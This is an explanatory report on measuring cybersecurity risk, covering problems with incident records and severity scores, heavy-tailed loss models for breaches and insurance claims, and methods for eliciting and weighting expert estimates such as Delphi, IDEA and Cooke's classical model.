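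Adversarial risk analysis, which researchers first developed for counterterrorism, is designed for attackers who react. The defender estimates the probabilities of the attacker's possible actions before working out the best defence. Oltramari and Kott note that a company faces a large and uncertain number of attackers, which makes this harder. The method also needs more inputs, such as what the attackers want, and experts will usually have to supply them. It can therefore correct the assumption that attackers never react, but it can also make the result depend even more on judgement.

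Past frequencies still have some use. A firm with a long record of the same minor fraud can still expect it next year. The argument against them is much stronger for a new defence or a new kind of attack, because the old record predates the change in how attackers or defenders operate.

### Incidents that nobody sees

A thief who copies a database leaves the original in place, so the company may never discover the theft. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, warned in 2010 that attacks nobody has observed cannot contribute to a metric. Herley and van Oorschot quote its conclusion: "It is not possible to definitively measure a level of security."

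Incomplete detection can make an improvement look like a decline. A company might suffer 20 intrusions in a year and notice half of them, so it records 10. If it then buys better monitoring and defences, it might suffer 15 intrusions the next year, notice 80% of them and record 12. Its recorded frequency would rise by a fifth although it had become safer. A comparison between two companies can go wrong in the same way if one looks harder for intruders.

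This weakens an estimate of money lost less than it weakens a claim about security in general. A theft that never costs the company anything is not a loss event, whether or not anyone notices it. But some costs arrive years later, and others fall on customers whose data the thief sells. The company's figure leaves out the customers' losses unless they lead to lawsuits, fines or lost business for the company.

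### Claims that no observation can refute

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, starts from the observation that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but the absence of one doesn't show that it is secure, because the attack may not have happened yet.

Herley shows that observation cannot refute any claim that some measure is necessary for security. For example, to refute the claim that a password must have at least eight characters to be secure, someone would have to produce a shorter password that is secure. Herley has used a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but an attacker could still guess it tomorrow, so neither those fifteen years nor another fifteen would refute the claim.

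Even the weaker claim that a measure improves security is hard to refute. Researchers can compare people who adopt the measure with people who do not, and less fraud among the adopters would support the claim. But if there is no difference, defenders of the claim can say that the measure may protect against an event that has not happened yet, just as lifeboats make no difference to passengers until a ship sinks. They can also say that attackers may have found an easier route for now, or that the study may have been too small.

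Herley uses an attack that hits one user in a million each year to show how a study can be too small. Suppose a measure halves that risk, and researchers follow ten million users with it and ten million without it for a year. They would expect five victims in the first group and ten in the second. If the measure did nothing, chance would still split 15 victims at least that unevenly about 30% of the time.

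As a result, the list of recommended measures can only grow, because new attacks give reasons to add measures but no observation gives a reason to remove one. Herley cites a calculation that following the advice to use a different random password for each of 100 accounts would mean memorising 4,525 random bits, about as much as the first 1,362 digits of pi.

Herley's argument counts less against risk figures than against checklists. The proof depends on claims that have no time limit. Nobody can refute the claim that an attacker will guess a password some day, but a year of observation can refute the claim that an attacker will guess it this year. Records can likewise count against an estimate of 0.28 thefts a year, but not against a "high" rating that gives no period or probability. Herley answers the complaint that risk analysis lacks probabilities for many attacks by pointing out that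 people who rely on irrefutable claims instead still have to judge subjectively which of them are plausible.

In practice, a single company cannot collect enough records. In the worked example, the PERT means imply 0.28 thefts a year and the most likely values imply 0.20. A standard statistical calculation suggests that telling these rates apart with reasonable confidence would take about 200 company-years of data. Two hundred similar companies could provide that in one year if they shared their records and their thefts were independent. That would test only the frequency of thefts, not the size of the losses.

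### Arithmetic on severity scores

Many security teams work with scores instead of dollars. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates each publicly known software flaw from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage that could do. An analyst considers, for example, whether the attacker needs special access or a victim's cooperation, and whether the attack would expose data or disable the system.

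As with the grades in a risk matrix, the scale for vulnerability scores does not define how much worse an 8 is than a 4, but teams still add the scores. Oltramari and Kott report that risk metrics are often sums of these scores or counts of missing patches, which leave out how the flaws are spread across machines and how the machines connect.

The sum is unreliable because spacing the scores differently can reverse the ranking of two networks, even when the flaws stay in the same order of seriousness. Suppose one network has flaws scoring 9 and 3, for a total of 12, and another has flaws scoring 7 and 6, for a total of 13. The second network looks worse. If the designers of the scale had spaced the scores so that the 7 was a 5 and the 6 was a 4, the second network's total would be 9, and the first would look worse.

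Multiplication causes a similar problem. *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (Galhardo, Mell and colleagues, 2020) examines a formula for ranking the most dangerous types of software error. The formula rescales each type's frequency and average CVSS score, then multiplies the two. The paper applies it to 17,308 flaws from 2019, which fell into 124 types. The formula's top 20 were exactly the 20 most common types and included only one of the ten most severe.

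Frequency decides the ranking almost alone because it varies much more than average severity does. A few types of error are extremely common, and most are rare. Galhardo and colleagues replaced the frequency with the logarithm of its logarithm, which shrinks the large differences and gives severity more influence.

It is hard to say whether this made the list more accurate. If CVSS scores were proportional to damage, frequency times average score would measure total damage, and the most common types might belong at the top. If they are not, neither version of the formula has a clear unit. Galhardo and colleagues chose the double logarithm to balance the two factors. That is a reasonable aim for a list, but they did not derive the double logarithm from records of harm.

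Dollar estimates avoid this objection, because two losses of $5 million add up to $10 million. FAIR's percentiles for attackers and controls are only rankings, but the model uses them to determine which is higher, and rankings are enough for that.

### Plausible assumptions and accurate predictions

Herley and van Oorschot argue that a model should be judged by its predictions, so inspecting its logic and data, as Jones suggests, is no substitute for testing its forecasts. They add that the difficulty of testing a model is no reason to assume it would pass. They borrow an example from the economist Milton Friedman, in which a formula for falling objects that ignores air resistance works for a brick but not for a feather. Its users learn which objects it works for by dropping them.

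In 1978, Robert Morris and Ken Thompson recommended that users include digits and special characters in their passwords, assuming that this would push people towards random-looking choices. The assumption sounded reasonable, and organisations enforced the rule for decades. Few people tested the assumption, partly because systems store passwords in a scrambled form that hides how users have responded to the rule. When researchers obtained data, they found that the rule did not have the predicted effect.

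A common measure of password strength estimated a password's entropy, or unpredictability, with a crude formula. Matt Weir and colleagues showed that this estimate corresponded poorly to how well passwords resisted guessing. Joseph Bonneau then analysed anonymised data on 70 million Yahoo passwords and proposed measures based on partial guessing, which Herley and van Oorschot consider more useful.

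Researchers tested a measure, found it inadequate and proposed a better one, which is much what Shostack had in mind when he asked for narrower targets. They could do so because guesses are easy to make and count. Even the better measure leaves out part of what a company wants to know. Resistance to guessing helps only if an attacker tries to guess, and Herley points out that no password test can establish whether one will.

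## The case for modelling from recorded losses

Password researchers found a better measure once they had real passwords to study. Actuaries and data researchers want to study cyber losses from real data too. They fit probability curves to past incidents and use expert opinion only where the records run out.

Banks have a longer history of combining recorded losses with expert scenarios. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) note that the Basel II banking rules required banks' internal models of operational losses to draw on their own records, outside data and expert scenarios, and to reflect the state of their controls. Some researchers would rely on scenarios for rare, severe breaches because there are few records of them. Malavasi and colleagues use only records, drawn from Advisen's commercial database of more than 132,000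 cyber events.

### Counts, sizes and totals

Insurers divide the cost of claims into frequency and severity, which Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) defines as the number of claims per policy and the average cost per claim. These correspond to FAIR's loss event frequency and loss magnitude, but the modeller estimates frequency and severity from past incidents.

The first step is to choose a probability distribution for the number of incidents in a year. The Poisson distribution used for the stolen database has a variance equal to its mean, but real counts often vary more than that. For example, five years with 0, 1, 9, 2 and 8 incidents have a mean of 4 but a variance of 17.5. A negative binomial distribution has an extra parameter for this wider spread, which can arise when some firms or periods have higher incident rates than others.

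The second step is to fit a curve to the sizes of the losses. A common choice is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses form a bell curve. Modellers often fit a separate curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to losses above a chosen threshold. Far out in its tail, the chance of a loss larger than *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^α, where α is the tail index. A loss ten times larger is a hundred times rarer if α is 2, but only ten times rarer if α is 1.

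The threshold has to be low enough to leave enough losses to fit the curve, but high enough that ordinary losses don't determine the shape of a curve meant for extreme ones.

The last step combines the two curves. If *N* is the number of incidents in a year and *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on are their costs, the year's total is:

*Z* = *Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*ₙ, with *n* = *N*

A computer draws a count, draws a loss for each incident and adds them up, as it did for the stolen database.

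The standard version assumes that the number of losses and the size of each are all independent of one another. This assumption can fail badly. *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020), by the security research firm Cyentia Institute, covers 103 of the largest cyber losses from 2015 to 2019, which came to $18 billion. A single malware campaign, NotPetya, caused nearly a fifth of that total. An insurer that modelled each victim separately would underestimate the chance of so many large claims arriving together.

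### Averages that do not settle

Suppose an insurer has records of ten breaches, which cost $50,000, $100,000, $150,000, $300,000, $500,000, $700,000, $1.2 million, $2 million, $5 million and $40 million. The mean is $5 million and the median is $600,000. Without the largest breach, the mean falls to $1.1 million, while the median falls only to $500,000.

Recorded cyber losses have this heavy-tailed pattern. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) puts the median loss from publicly reported incidents between 2015 and 2024 at $603,000, and the 95th percentile at $32 million. If losses follow a log-normal distribution with those two values, the costliest 5% of incidents account for about 78% of all losses. An insurer with records of 20 incidents has a 36% chance of having none from that costliest 5%, in which case its estimate of the average loss will probably be far too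 low.

A Pareto tail can be worse, because its mean is infinite if the tail index is 1 or less. No company can lose an infinite amount, but an infinite mean in the model means that the average of the recorded losses may keep jumping upwards as new extreme losses occur.

The records may not show which curve is right. Suppose one modeller uses a log-normal curve throughout, while another switches at $32 million to a Pareto tail with an index of 1. Their estimates of the loss that one incident in 200 exceeds are close, at $303 million and $320 million, and it would take thousands of incidents to tell the curves apart. Yet the first curve has a mean of $11 million and the second an infinite mean, so any estimate of the average loss depends heavily on which curve the modeller chooses.

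### A decade of breaches without growth

In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) applied these methods to US data breaches, measuring size by the number of records exposed. They used the non-profit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's public list, which gave record counts for 2,253 breaches between 2005 and September 2015.

Edwards and colleagues tested more than 20 curves against the breach sizes, and only the log-normal passed. Log-normal curves arise when things grow by a percentage of their current size, as companies do, so they speculate that breach sizes follow the growth of companies and their customer records. However, their preliminary check on US universities found no significant correlation between enrolment and breach size.

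Most days had no reported breach, and few had more than two. A Poisson distribution fitted these daily counts very poorly, but a negative binomial fitted well. This may be because breach rates differ between organisations, or because companies bunch their announcements on Fridays and before holidays to attract less attention.

To look for trends, Edwards and colleagues separated 1,412 negligent breaches, such as lost laptops, from 781 malicious ones. They allowed the typical size and daily rate of each kind to change over time, then compared models using a criterion that rewards a close fit but penalises extra terms. In every case, the best model had no trend. They also found no growth in breaches of 500,000 records or more.

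Heavy tails help explain why the headlines suggested otherwise. The security company Symantec reported a 493% rise in exposed records from 2012 to 2013, or 282% after a correction to one breach. When Edwards and colleagues simulated a decade of breaches with no underlying trend, 17.6% of year-to-year changes were rises of at least 282%.

The same scatter can also hide real growth. With 781 malicious breaches of such varied sizes, the criterion would usually reject a trend smaller than about 10% a year. Even if the typical malicious breach doubled in size over the decade, the method would probably still have selected the model without a trend.

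### Why the forecast rose from 31% to 53.6%

The journal paper gives a 53.6% chance of a US breach of at least 10 million records in the year from September 2015. The workshop version, *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2015), gives 31% for the year from February 2015. Neither paper explains the difference, but the models differ in two ways.

The workshop version estimated that malicious breaches were getting smaller by 15.6% a year, and its forecast continued that decline. The journal version has no trend and replaces the log-normal curve for negligent breaches with a log-skewnormal one, which can give more weight to large breaches. The published parameters approximately reproduce both forecasts and show how much each change contributed.

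| Breaches of at least 10 million records | Workshop version | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Expected malicious breaches per year | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Expected negligent breaches per year | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Chance of at least one breach in the year | 29% | 53% |

More than three-quarters of the increase in expected breaches comes from malicious breaches, mainly because the downward trend has gone. The journal version has only 14 more malicious breaches than the workshop version, but the incidents disclosed between the two versions included breaches of 11 million records at the health insurer Premera, 21.5 million at the US Office of Personnel Management and 37 million at the dating site Ashley Madison. A few huge breaches at the end of the period were probably enough to cancel a gentle decline.

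The two versions also performed differently when tested on recent breaches. The workshop model was fitted to data up to 2013, and the thefts at the retailer Home Depot and the health insurer Anthem took the total number of exposed records well outside its 95% range. The journal model, fitted to data up to September 2014, had a range wide enough to include Anthem and the three later breaches, though the extra width also makes it less informative.

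### Cyentia's typical losses

Cyentia measures losses in dollars, using the database, now owned by Zywave, that Malavasi and colleagues used. Its 2022 study put a typical loss at $266,000 and the 95th percentile at $52 million. The 2025 figures were $603,000 and $32 million, so typical losses seem to have more than doubled while extreme ones have fallen.

Part of the first change comes from redefining the typical loss. Cyentia Institute used to report the geometric mean, found by averaging the logarithms of the losses, but now reports the median. The new geometric mean is $464,000, so under the old definition the typical loss rose by about three-quarters. The two measures would be equal if the losses followed a log-normal curve. They differ because the data contain a growing cluster of small losses, mostly from accidental disclosures, so a single log-normal curve does not fit the data well.

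The study has other candidates for a typical loss too. The median of the losses recorded for 2024 is $950,000, and a model of the trend since 2008 ends at $2.9 million. An analyst could defend any of the three as an input, although the largest is nearly five times the smallest. The size of the firm matters as well:

| Victim's annual revenue | Median loss | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $100 million | $357,000 | $9.1 million |
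| $100 million to $1 billion | $467,000 | $12.3 million |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $1.8 million | $61.8 million |
| More than $10 billion | $2.2 million | $266.2 million |

Cyentia also found that reported incidents rose from about 450 a quarter in 2008 to about 3,000 in 2024. This does not refute Edwards and colleagues, who studied a narrower class of incident and an earlier period. Cyentia's counts also levelled off in the mid-2010s, then rose sharply from about 2019 as ransomware spread. Cyentia attributes some of the earlier growth to new disclosure laws, which increase reporting even if the number of incidents stays the same.

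Cyentia estimates that a typical firm's chance of having at least one incident in a year rose from 2.5% to 9.3% over the same period. The estimate covers only organisations in the incident database, so it leaves out firms that have never reported an incident. Cyentia prefers this higher estimate because it is more cautious, which is a judgement about how to use the data.

### Missing incidents and missing costs

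Most publicly reported incidents have no recorded cost. Malavasi and colleagues could use only 3,792 of their 132,126 events, under 3%, after removing those without a monetary loss or basic facts about the company. If expensive incidents are more likely to have a published cost, the average recorded loss will be too high. But each recorded loss may itself be too low, because Cyentia's figures mostly cover direct costs, such as incident response, lost revenue and legal settlements, and usually leave out indirect ones, such as damage to reputation.

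The source of the records can affect a model's results more than any calculation that follows. Cyentia compared the 2024 losses in its data with those that Feedly, a threat-intelligence company, had collected from media coverage. The median loss in Feedly's data was $28.5 million, 30 times higher than in Cyentia's, because journalists tend to write about major breaches.

Insurance claims include many incidents that never make the news. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) draws on 38,181 US claims with recorded losses from 2019 to 2025. The median loss is $83,000, about a seventh of Cyentia's. Verizon says only that the average has seven figures, because it considers the median more representative. By contrast, the headline figure in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) is an average, $4.99 million.

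| Source | Incidents covered | Typical loss | Large losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | US insurance claims, 2019–2025 | Median $83,000 | 2.5% exceed $5 million |
| Cyentia Institute | Public records, 2015–2024 | Median $603,000; mean $14 million | 5% exceed $32 million |
| Feedly data in Cyentia's study | Media coverage, 2024 | Median $28.5 million | 5% exceed $787 million |
| IBM | Data breaches worldwide | Mean $4.99 million | Not given |

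Verizon describes its figures as a floor. They include the deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays, but not uninsured costs or reputational damage. They also exclude claims on which the insurer paid nothing and expected to pay nothing, often because the loss was smaller than the deductible. The recorded losses are smaller because they omit uninsured costs, but the absence of the smallest claims raises the median.

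To calculate its expected loss per year, the company with the customer database needs a mean loss per theft. If it keeps its estimate of 0.28 thefts a year, IBM's average gives an annualised loss expectancy of $1.4 million and Cyentia's mean gives $3.9 million, compared with $569,000 from its own staff's estimates. The recorded averages come from real incidents, but the companies involved may be much larger or hold different data, so someone still has to decide which of them resemble this one.

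Claims data also depend on who the insurer's customers are. In Verizon's study, the median loss is about $38,000 for businesses with annual revenue below $25 million and about $283,000 for those above $250 million. The costliest 2.5% of claims exceed about $1 million for the smaller businesses and $22 million for the larger ones. A model built on claims from one insurer's small customers would badly underestimate the losses of another insurer's large ones.

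The average payment also depends on what an insurer or broker counts. Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) describes an analysis by the broker Willis of 5,500 claims in 95 countries, on which insurers paid around $1 billion. That is about $180,000 per claim, compared with an average of at least $1 million in Verizon's data. Some of the gap may arise because Verizon includes deductibles and money set aside for open claims.

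### How a few doubtful losses change a premium

The largest losses have the most influence on a model, and they may also be the least reliable. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* that recorded losses of $1 billion or more are often rounded and vague. Some are legal awards that the company will probably never pay in full.

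Removing one such loss can change the model substantially. For the ten breaches above, a standard estimate from the losses over $1.2 million gives a tail index of 0.55, which implies an infinite mean. Without the $40 million breach, the index rises to 1.03 and the implied mean is finite. Three losses are far too few for a serious estimate, but estimates from larger datasets can also change when one loss is removed.

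Peters and colleagues used several methods to estimate tail indices for each industry in the Advisen data. Nearly all the estimates were below 1, which implies an infinite mean loss. Some methods fitted a Pareto curve to every loss, including one of $1, so their estimates may reflect the small losses more than the large ones. The researchers then used a more careful estimator that allows for the removal of the largest losses, and calculated how much a company worth $1 billion would pay to insure itself for up to 10% of its wealth.

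| Industry | Largest fall in premium after trimming |
|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 86% |
| Administrative and support services | 93% |
| Information | 99.3% |
| Professional and technical services | 99.5% |
| Public administration | 99.6% |

At the bottom of the table, a premium of $1 million would fall to $4,000. In the first two industries, the estimates stabilised once the researchers removed enough losses, which suggests that a few extreme records had been distorting them. In the other three, the tail stayed heavy and the result still depended on how many losses they removed.

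Peters and colleagues showed that the model is sensitive, but they did not compare these premiums with what insurers charge, so they have not shown that insurers misprice policies. A lower premium is also not necessarily a better one. Trimming the largest losses corrects the model if those losses are errors, but if they are genuine, it removes the disasters that customers most want to insure against. To decide whether to trim them, someone has to investigate the individual records or make a judgement about them.

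When the researchers also varied their estimates of how closely losses in the five industries move together, the annual premium for a combined portfolio changed by only about 4%. The heavy tails had a more serious effect. Pooling different customers normally reduces an insurer's risk, but here the pooled portfolio had a larger extreme loss than the weighted average of its parts.

### Records of attacks that have changed

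Even a perfect record of past losses would go out of date. In Cyentia's data, the 90th percentile loss from intrusions without ransomware fell from $221 million in 2008 to $7.4 million in 2024, while for ransomware it rose from $5 million to $27.6 million. A curve fitted to the whole period would not describe current losses from either kind of attack.

Using only recent data reduces this problem but leaves fewer extreme losses to learn from. The newest records are also incomplete because many incidents become public late. Cyentia's count of incidents seemed to drop at the end of 2024, but Feedly's data suggested that the drop only reflected late reporting.

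Losses can also change too quickly for a yearly update to catch. In Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026), known software vulnerabilities account for 7% of the insurer's losses so far in 2026, down from 25% in the second half of 2024. The change was even more abrupt among retailers, according to Resilience's *2025 Cyber Risk Report*. They had almost no material losses in its portfolio in 2024, but criminals targeted the sector in 2025 and the average loss reached $2.6 million. Resilience attributes this to attackers discovering that retailers were good targets for extortion, not to a sudden weakness in retailers' systems. A model fitted to its retail claims at the end of 2024 would have predicted almost no losses, and only an opinion about what criminals might do next could have raised the estimate.

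## How reliable expert estimates are and how their errors spread

Expert opinions about what criminals will do next are useful only if the experts are right often enough. FAIR's supporters think trained experts are, provided they give their estimates as ranges. Researchers have tested parts of this claim, but mostly outside cybersecurity.

### Combining several opinions

A company usually asks more than one person for an estimate. According to the FAIR Institute's *Aggregating expert opinion in risk analysis*, the most common way to combine their opinions is an unstructured meeting where they discuss the available research. In these meetings, people defer to whoever is most senior or talks the most, and their estimates tend to move towards the first number mentioned, an effect called anchoring.

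The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, replaces the meeting with anonymous questionnaires. Experts answer separately, and a facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them. The experts can then revise their answers, and the process repeats for a few rounds until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with the boss, but the summary still shows each expert the majority view, so some may move towards it without having learned anything.

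The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified version of Delphi. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the two extremes. Asking for the extremes first is meant to stop experts from anchoring on their best guess, and asking about confidence separately is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts then compare and discuss their answers, and each makes a second estimate in private. The analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

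When experts choose their own confidence levels, their ranges are hard to compare, so the analyst rescales them to a common level. Suppose an expert expects between one and five attempts on the customer database each year, with a best guess of two, and is 60% sure of the range. To turn this into a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives 0.5 to 6.5.

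Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* that the discussion in IDEA is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking, not to produce a consensus. The discussion doesn't always clear up the wording. In their pilot on AI-assisted malware, they discarded two experts' answers because the experts had misread the question.

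### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and the simplest form of IDEA give every expert's estimates equal weight. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. It is meant to counter overconfidence and the habit of trusting people for their reputation.

The analyst tests experts with calibration questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows the answers or soon will. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019), which applied the method to security experts, asked how many new types of ransomware had appeared in the last year. For each question, experts usually give three values, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four bands, and the analyst counts how many true values fall into each. The table shows two invented experts who each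 answered ten questions.

| Where the true value fell | Expected count | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Calibration score | | 0.55 | 0.014 |

The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, produce counts at least as far from the expected ones. If *s* is the share of true values in a band, *p* the expected share and *N* the number of questions, the analyst calculates

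2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

and looks up the result in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Expert A's result is 2.1, which is unremarkable. Expert B's is 10.6, which a well-calibrated expert would reach or exceed only about 1.4% of the time.

The analyst then multiplies the calibration score by a measure of how informative the ranges are, since an expert could otherwise score well by giving very wide ranges. If B's ranges are about half as wide as A's, and so roughly twice as informative, A still gets about 20 times as much weight as B. Experts who score below a chosen threshold get no weight.

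Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Scoring experts on more questions makes the scores more trustworthy, but *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that it also takes up more of the experts' time. The questions should preferably be about events that haven't happened yet.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) points out that the calibration score treats the questions as independent, so a single anomaly that affects several answers can give a well-calibrated expert a very low score. If one malware campaign pushed three of the ten true values above expert A's 95% values, A's score would fall from 0.55 to about 0.06. This problem seems especially relevant to security, where questions about incident counts, ransom payments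 and insurance claims in the same year could easily be linked.

### Tests of the method in other fields

Usually nobody can check a panel's answers to the questions it was hired for, because a company that knew the true values would not have needed the panel. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore tested panels on calibration questions, whose true values are known. For each of 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, they calculated the experts' weights from 80% of these questions and tested the weighted panel on the rest. They averaged the results over every possible way to split the questions, which for a study with ten questions means 45 splits.

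On the combined score for calibration and informativeness, the weighted panel beat an equally weighted one in 26 of the 33 studies. A result at least this good would have a probability of about 0.001 if the weights made no difference. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 questions, and the weighted panel won in 42.

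The advantage of weighting comes from narrower ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, the weighted panels had an average calibration score of 0.43 and the equally weighted panels 0.54, while a perfectly calibrated assessor would average 0.5. The weights may help a company a lot if it needs ranges narrow enough to act on, but they add nothing if it only wants its ranges to contain the truth as often as they should.

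Cooke is testing his own method here, and earlier tests by others on older studies were less favourable. Robert Clemen, who asked how the weights perform on new questions, found that they did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found that the weighted panels did worse on new questions than on those used to set the weights.

Experts also differ in accuracy. Fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate, according to *Expert Elicitation*, an article on the classical model. To test whether the differences were due to chance, Cooke and his co-authors randomly reshuffled the answers among the members of each panel. Members differed much more in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, so some experts are consistently better than others. But weighting helps much less when a panel has no good expert. When the best expert's calibration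 score was above 0.5, the panel's combined score was on average 2.1 times as high with weighting as with equal weights. Otherwise, it was only 1.2 times as high.

Companies that don't want to test their experts can still improve their estimates by combining the experts' probability distributions with equal weights instead of averaging their best guesses. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their best guesses was 533, because a few very high guesses pulled it up, but the midpoint of their combined distributions was close to 200. Across 570 predictions, averaging best guesses typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining the distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with Cooke's weights. Cooke and colleagues describe the second difference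 as a 65% reduction in error, but a ratio of 1.65 is a reduction of about 39%.

Averaging the ends of ranges causes a related problem. If one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, the averages give a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. A risk analyst who averages several people's minimums and maximums before fitting a PERT curve makes this mistake. The averaging also hides the experts' disagreement, which may be the most useful information they provide.

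### Tests of security experts

Few studies compare security experts' estimates with what actually happened. Holm, Sommestad and colleagues did so in *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks* (2012), using Baltic Cyber Shield, an exercise in which a team of 16 attackers tried to break into networks defended by six teams. Beforehand, 15 participants estimated an attacker's chance of running their own code on a machine under eight sets of conditions. A model fitted to their answers predicted an 80.5% success rate for the one set that the exercise could test. The attackers made 169 attempts on the relevant machines and succeeded in 56, or 33.1%.

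All 15 experts' estimates, which ranged from 50% to 99%, were too high. Holm and his co-authors suggest giving more weight to better experts, perhaps with Cooke's method. That might have helped, but no weighting could have brought the average below 50%.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers assumed that the attackers had ordinary user access to the targeted services, which was not always true. Without that access, the model predicts 52%, which is closer but still too high. The questionnaire also didn't define an attack precisely. The attackers broke into every type of machine at least once, so an expert who counted a series of attempts as one attack had good reason to give a high number. Discussing the wording, as in IDEA, might have removed much of the error.

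Most companies can't test their experts this way, so they have to judge them by other signs. *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* (2014) checked three of these in four cybersecurity surveys with 271 participants. Neither experience nor self-rated expertise correlated significantly with calibration. Agreement with the other experts did, with an average correlation of 0.407, which corresponds to about 17% of the variation in calibration. Agreement is the best of the three signs, but it can't reveal an error that all the experts make, as happened at Baltic Cyber Shield.

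Security professionals become more confident with experience, according to *Bias and noise in security risk assessments* by de Wit, Pieters and van Gelder (2023). They surveyed 166 people who work in physical security or cybersecurity. About one in five said they felt confident in their likelihood estimates most of the time, even though they had exact information only sometimes or never.

The survey's respondents also imagined that they ran security at a pharmaceutical company and estimated the chance that someone would steal its intellectual property in the coming year. Their estimates ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle half between 32.5% and 80%. The description they all received gave almost no detail about the company, so some of this spread probably comes from people imagining different companies. An analyst's colleagues would know their own systems better, but they would also have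 to fill gaps in the scenario for themselves.

Other respondents saw a more detailed version, which specified who the thieves were, what they wanted and how they would get in. Each detail rules out some thefts, so the probability should fall, but the average estimate rose from 57.1% to 69.6%. This is the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story seems more likely than a general one that includes it. A second scenario showed almost no effect, with averages of 56.3% and 57.5%. But when respondents saw a general and a specific statement side by side and had to choose the more likely one, 81.6% of those in cybersecurity chose the specific one. A FAIR analyst who writes a vivid scenario to make the question clear may therefore also raise the estimate.

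Some evidence supports FAIR's approach of splitting a risk into parts. Sommestad, Karlzén and colleagues (2016), in *An empirical test of the perceived relationship between risk and the constituents*, examined whether people who rate the overall risk of a security threat multiply its probability by its severity. A model that added the two explained 54% or 38% of the variation in their ratings, depending on how risk was measured. Including the product as well explained only another 1.5 or 2.4 percentage points. Karlzen, Bengtsson and Hallberg, in *A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security Risk Assessments*, cite research in which raters agreed more when they assessed probability and severity separately. It therefore makes sense to have people estimate the parts and a computer multiply them, although people can agree on an estimate and still be wrong.

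Researchers have applied Cooke's method to security several times. *Quantifying information security risks using expert judgment elicitation* (2012) used it to develop probability distributions for models of cyberattacks, and *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* used it to combine estimates for 24 scenarios. *Experts as a service* (Australian Cyber Conference, 2026) proposes a platform on which security practitioners would forecast quantities such as downtime after a ransomware attack, with more weight given to those whose earlier forecasts were accurate. Evidence would accumulate quickly for common events but very slowly for rare ones.

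No published study appears to show that experts who do well on cybersecurity calibration questions also estimate a company's losses better. The most direct test of whether trained security experts' judgement is good enough is how often their 90% ranges for the frequency or cost of breaches contain the true value, and no published study appears to report this.

### From trivia to breaches

The training that Hubbard and Seiersen recommend relies on trivia questions, so its value depends on whether the skill carries over to questions about breaches. In *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, Welsh and Begg tested whether it carries over to petroleum engineering. Training with feedback worked well on general-knowledge questions, but the skill carried over only to a limited extent to petroleum engineering questions. They argue that participants did not recognise that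 the skill applied there too.

Two other studies are more encouraging. Kelly reports that a commercial calibration course improved overall calibration among 70 intelligence analysts tested before and after it. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, by Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging training modestly reduced their overconfidence and improved their accuracy, though football forecasters find out within days whether they were right.

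No published study appears to have tested whether trivia training improves estimates of cyber losses or attack frequencies. The petroleum result suggests that trainers should at least include security questions in the course and explain that the same technique applies there.

### How errors multiply

In the worked example, the staff's $10 million worst case for a stolen database is probably the hardest of the nine estimates to make. If they had said $30 million, the mean loss per theft would have been ($100,000 + $2,000,000 + $30,000,000)/6, or $5.35 million. At 0.28 thefts a year, the expected annual loss would rise from $569,000 to about $1.51 million.

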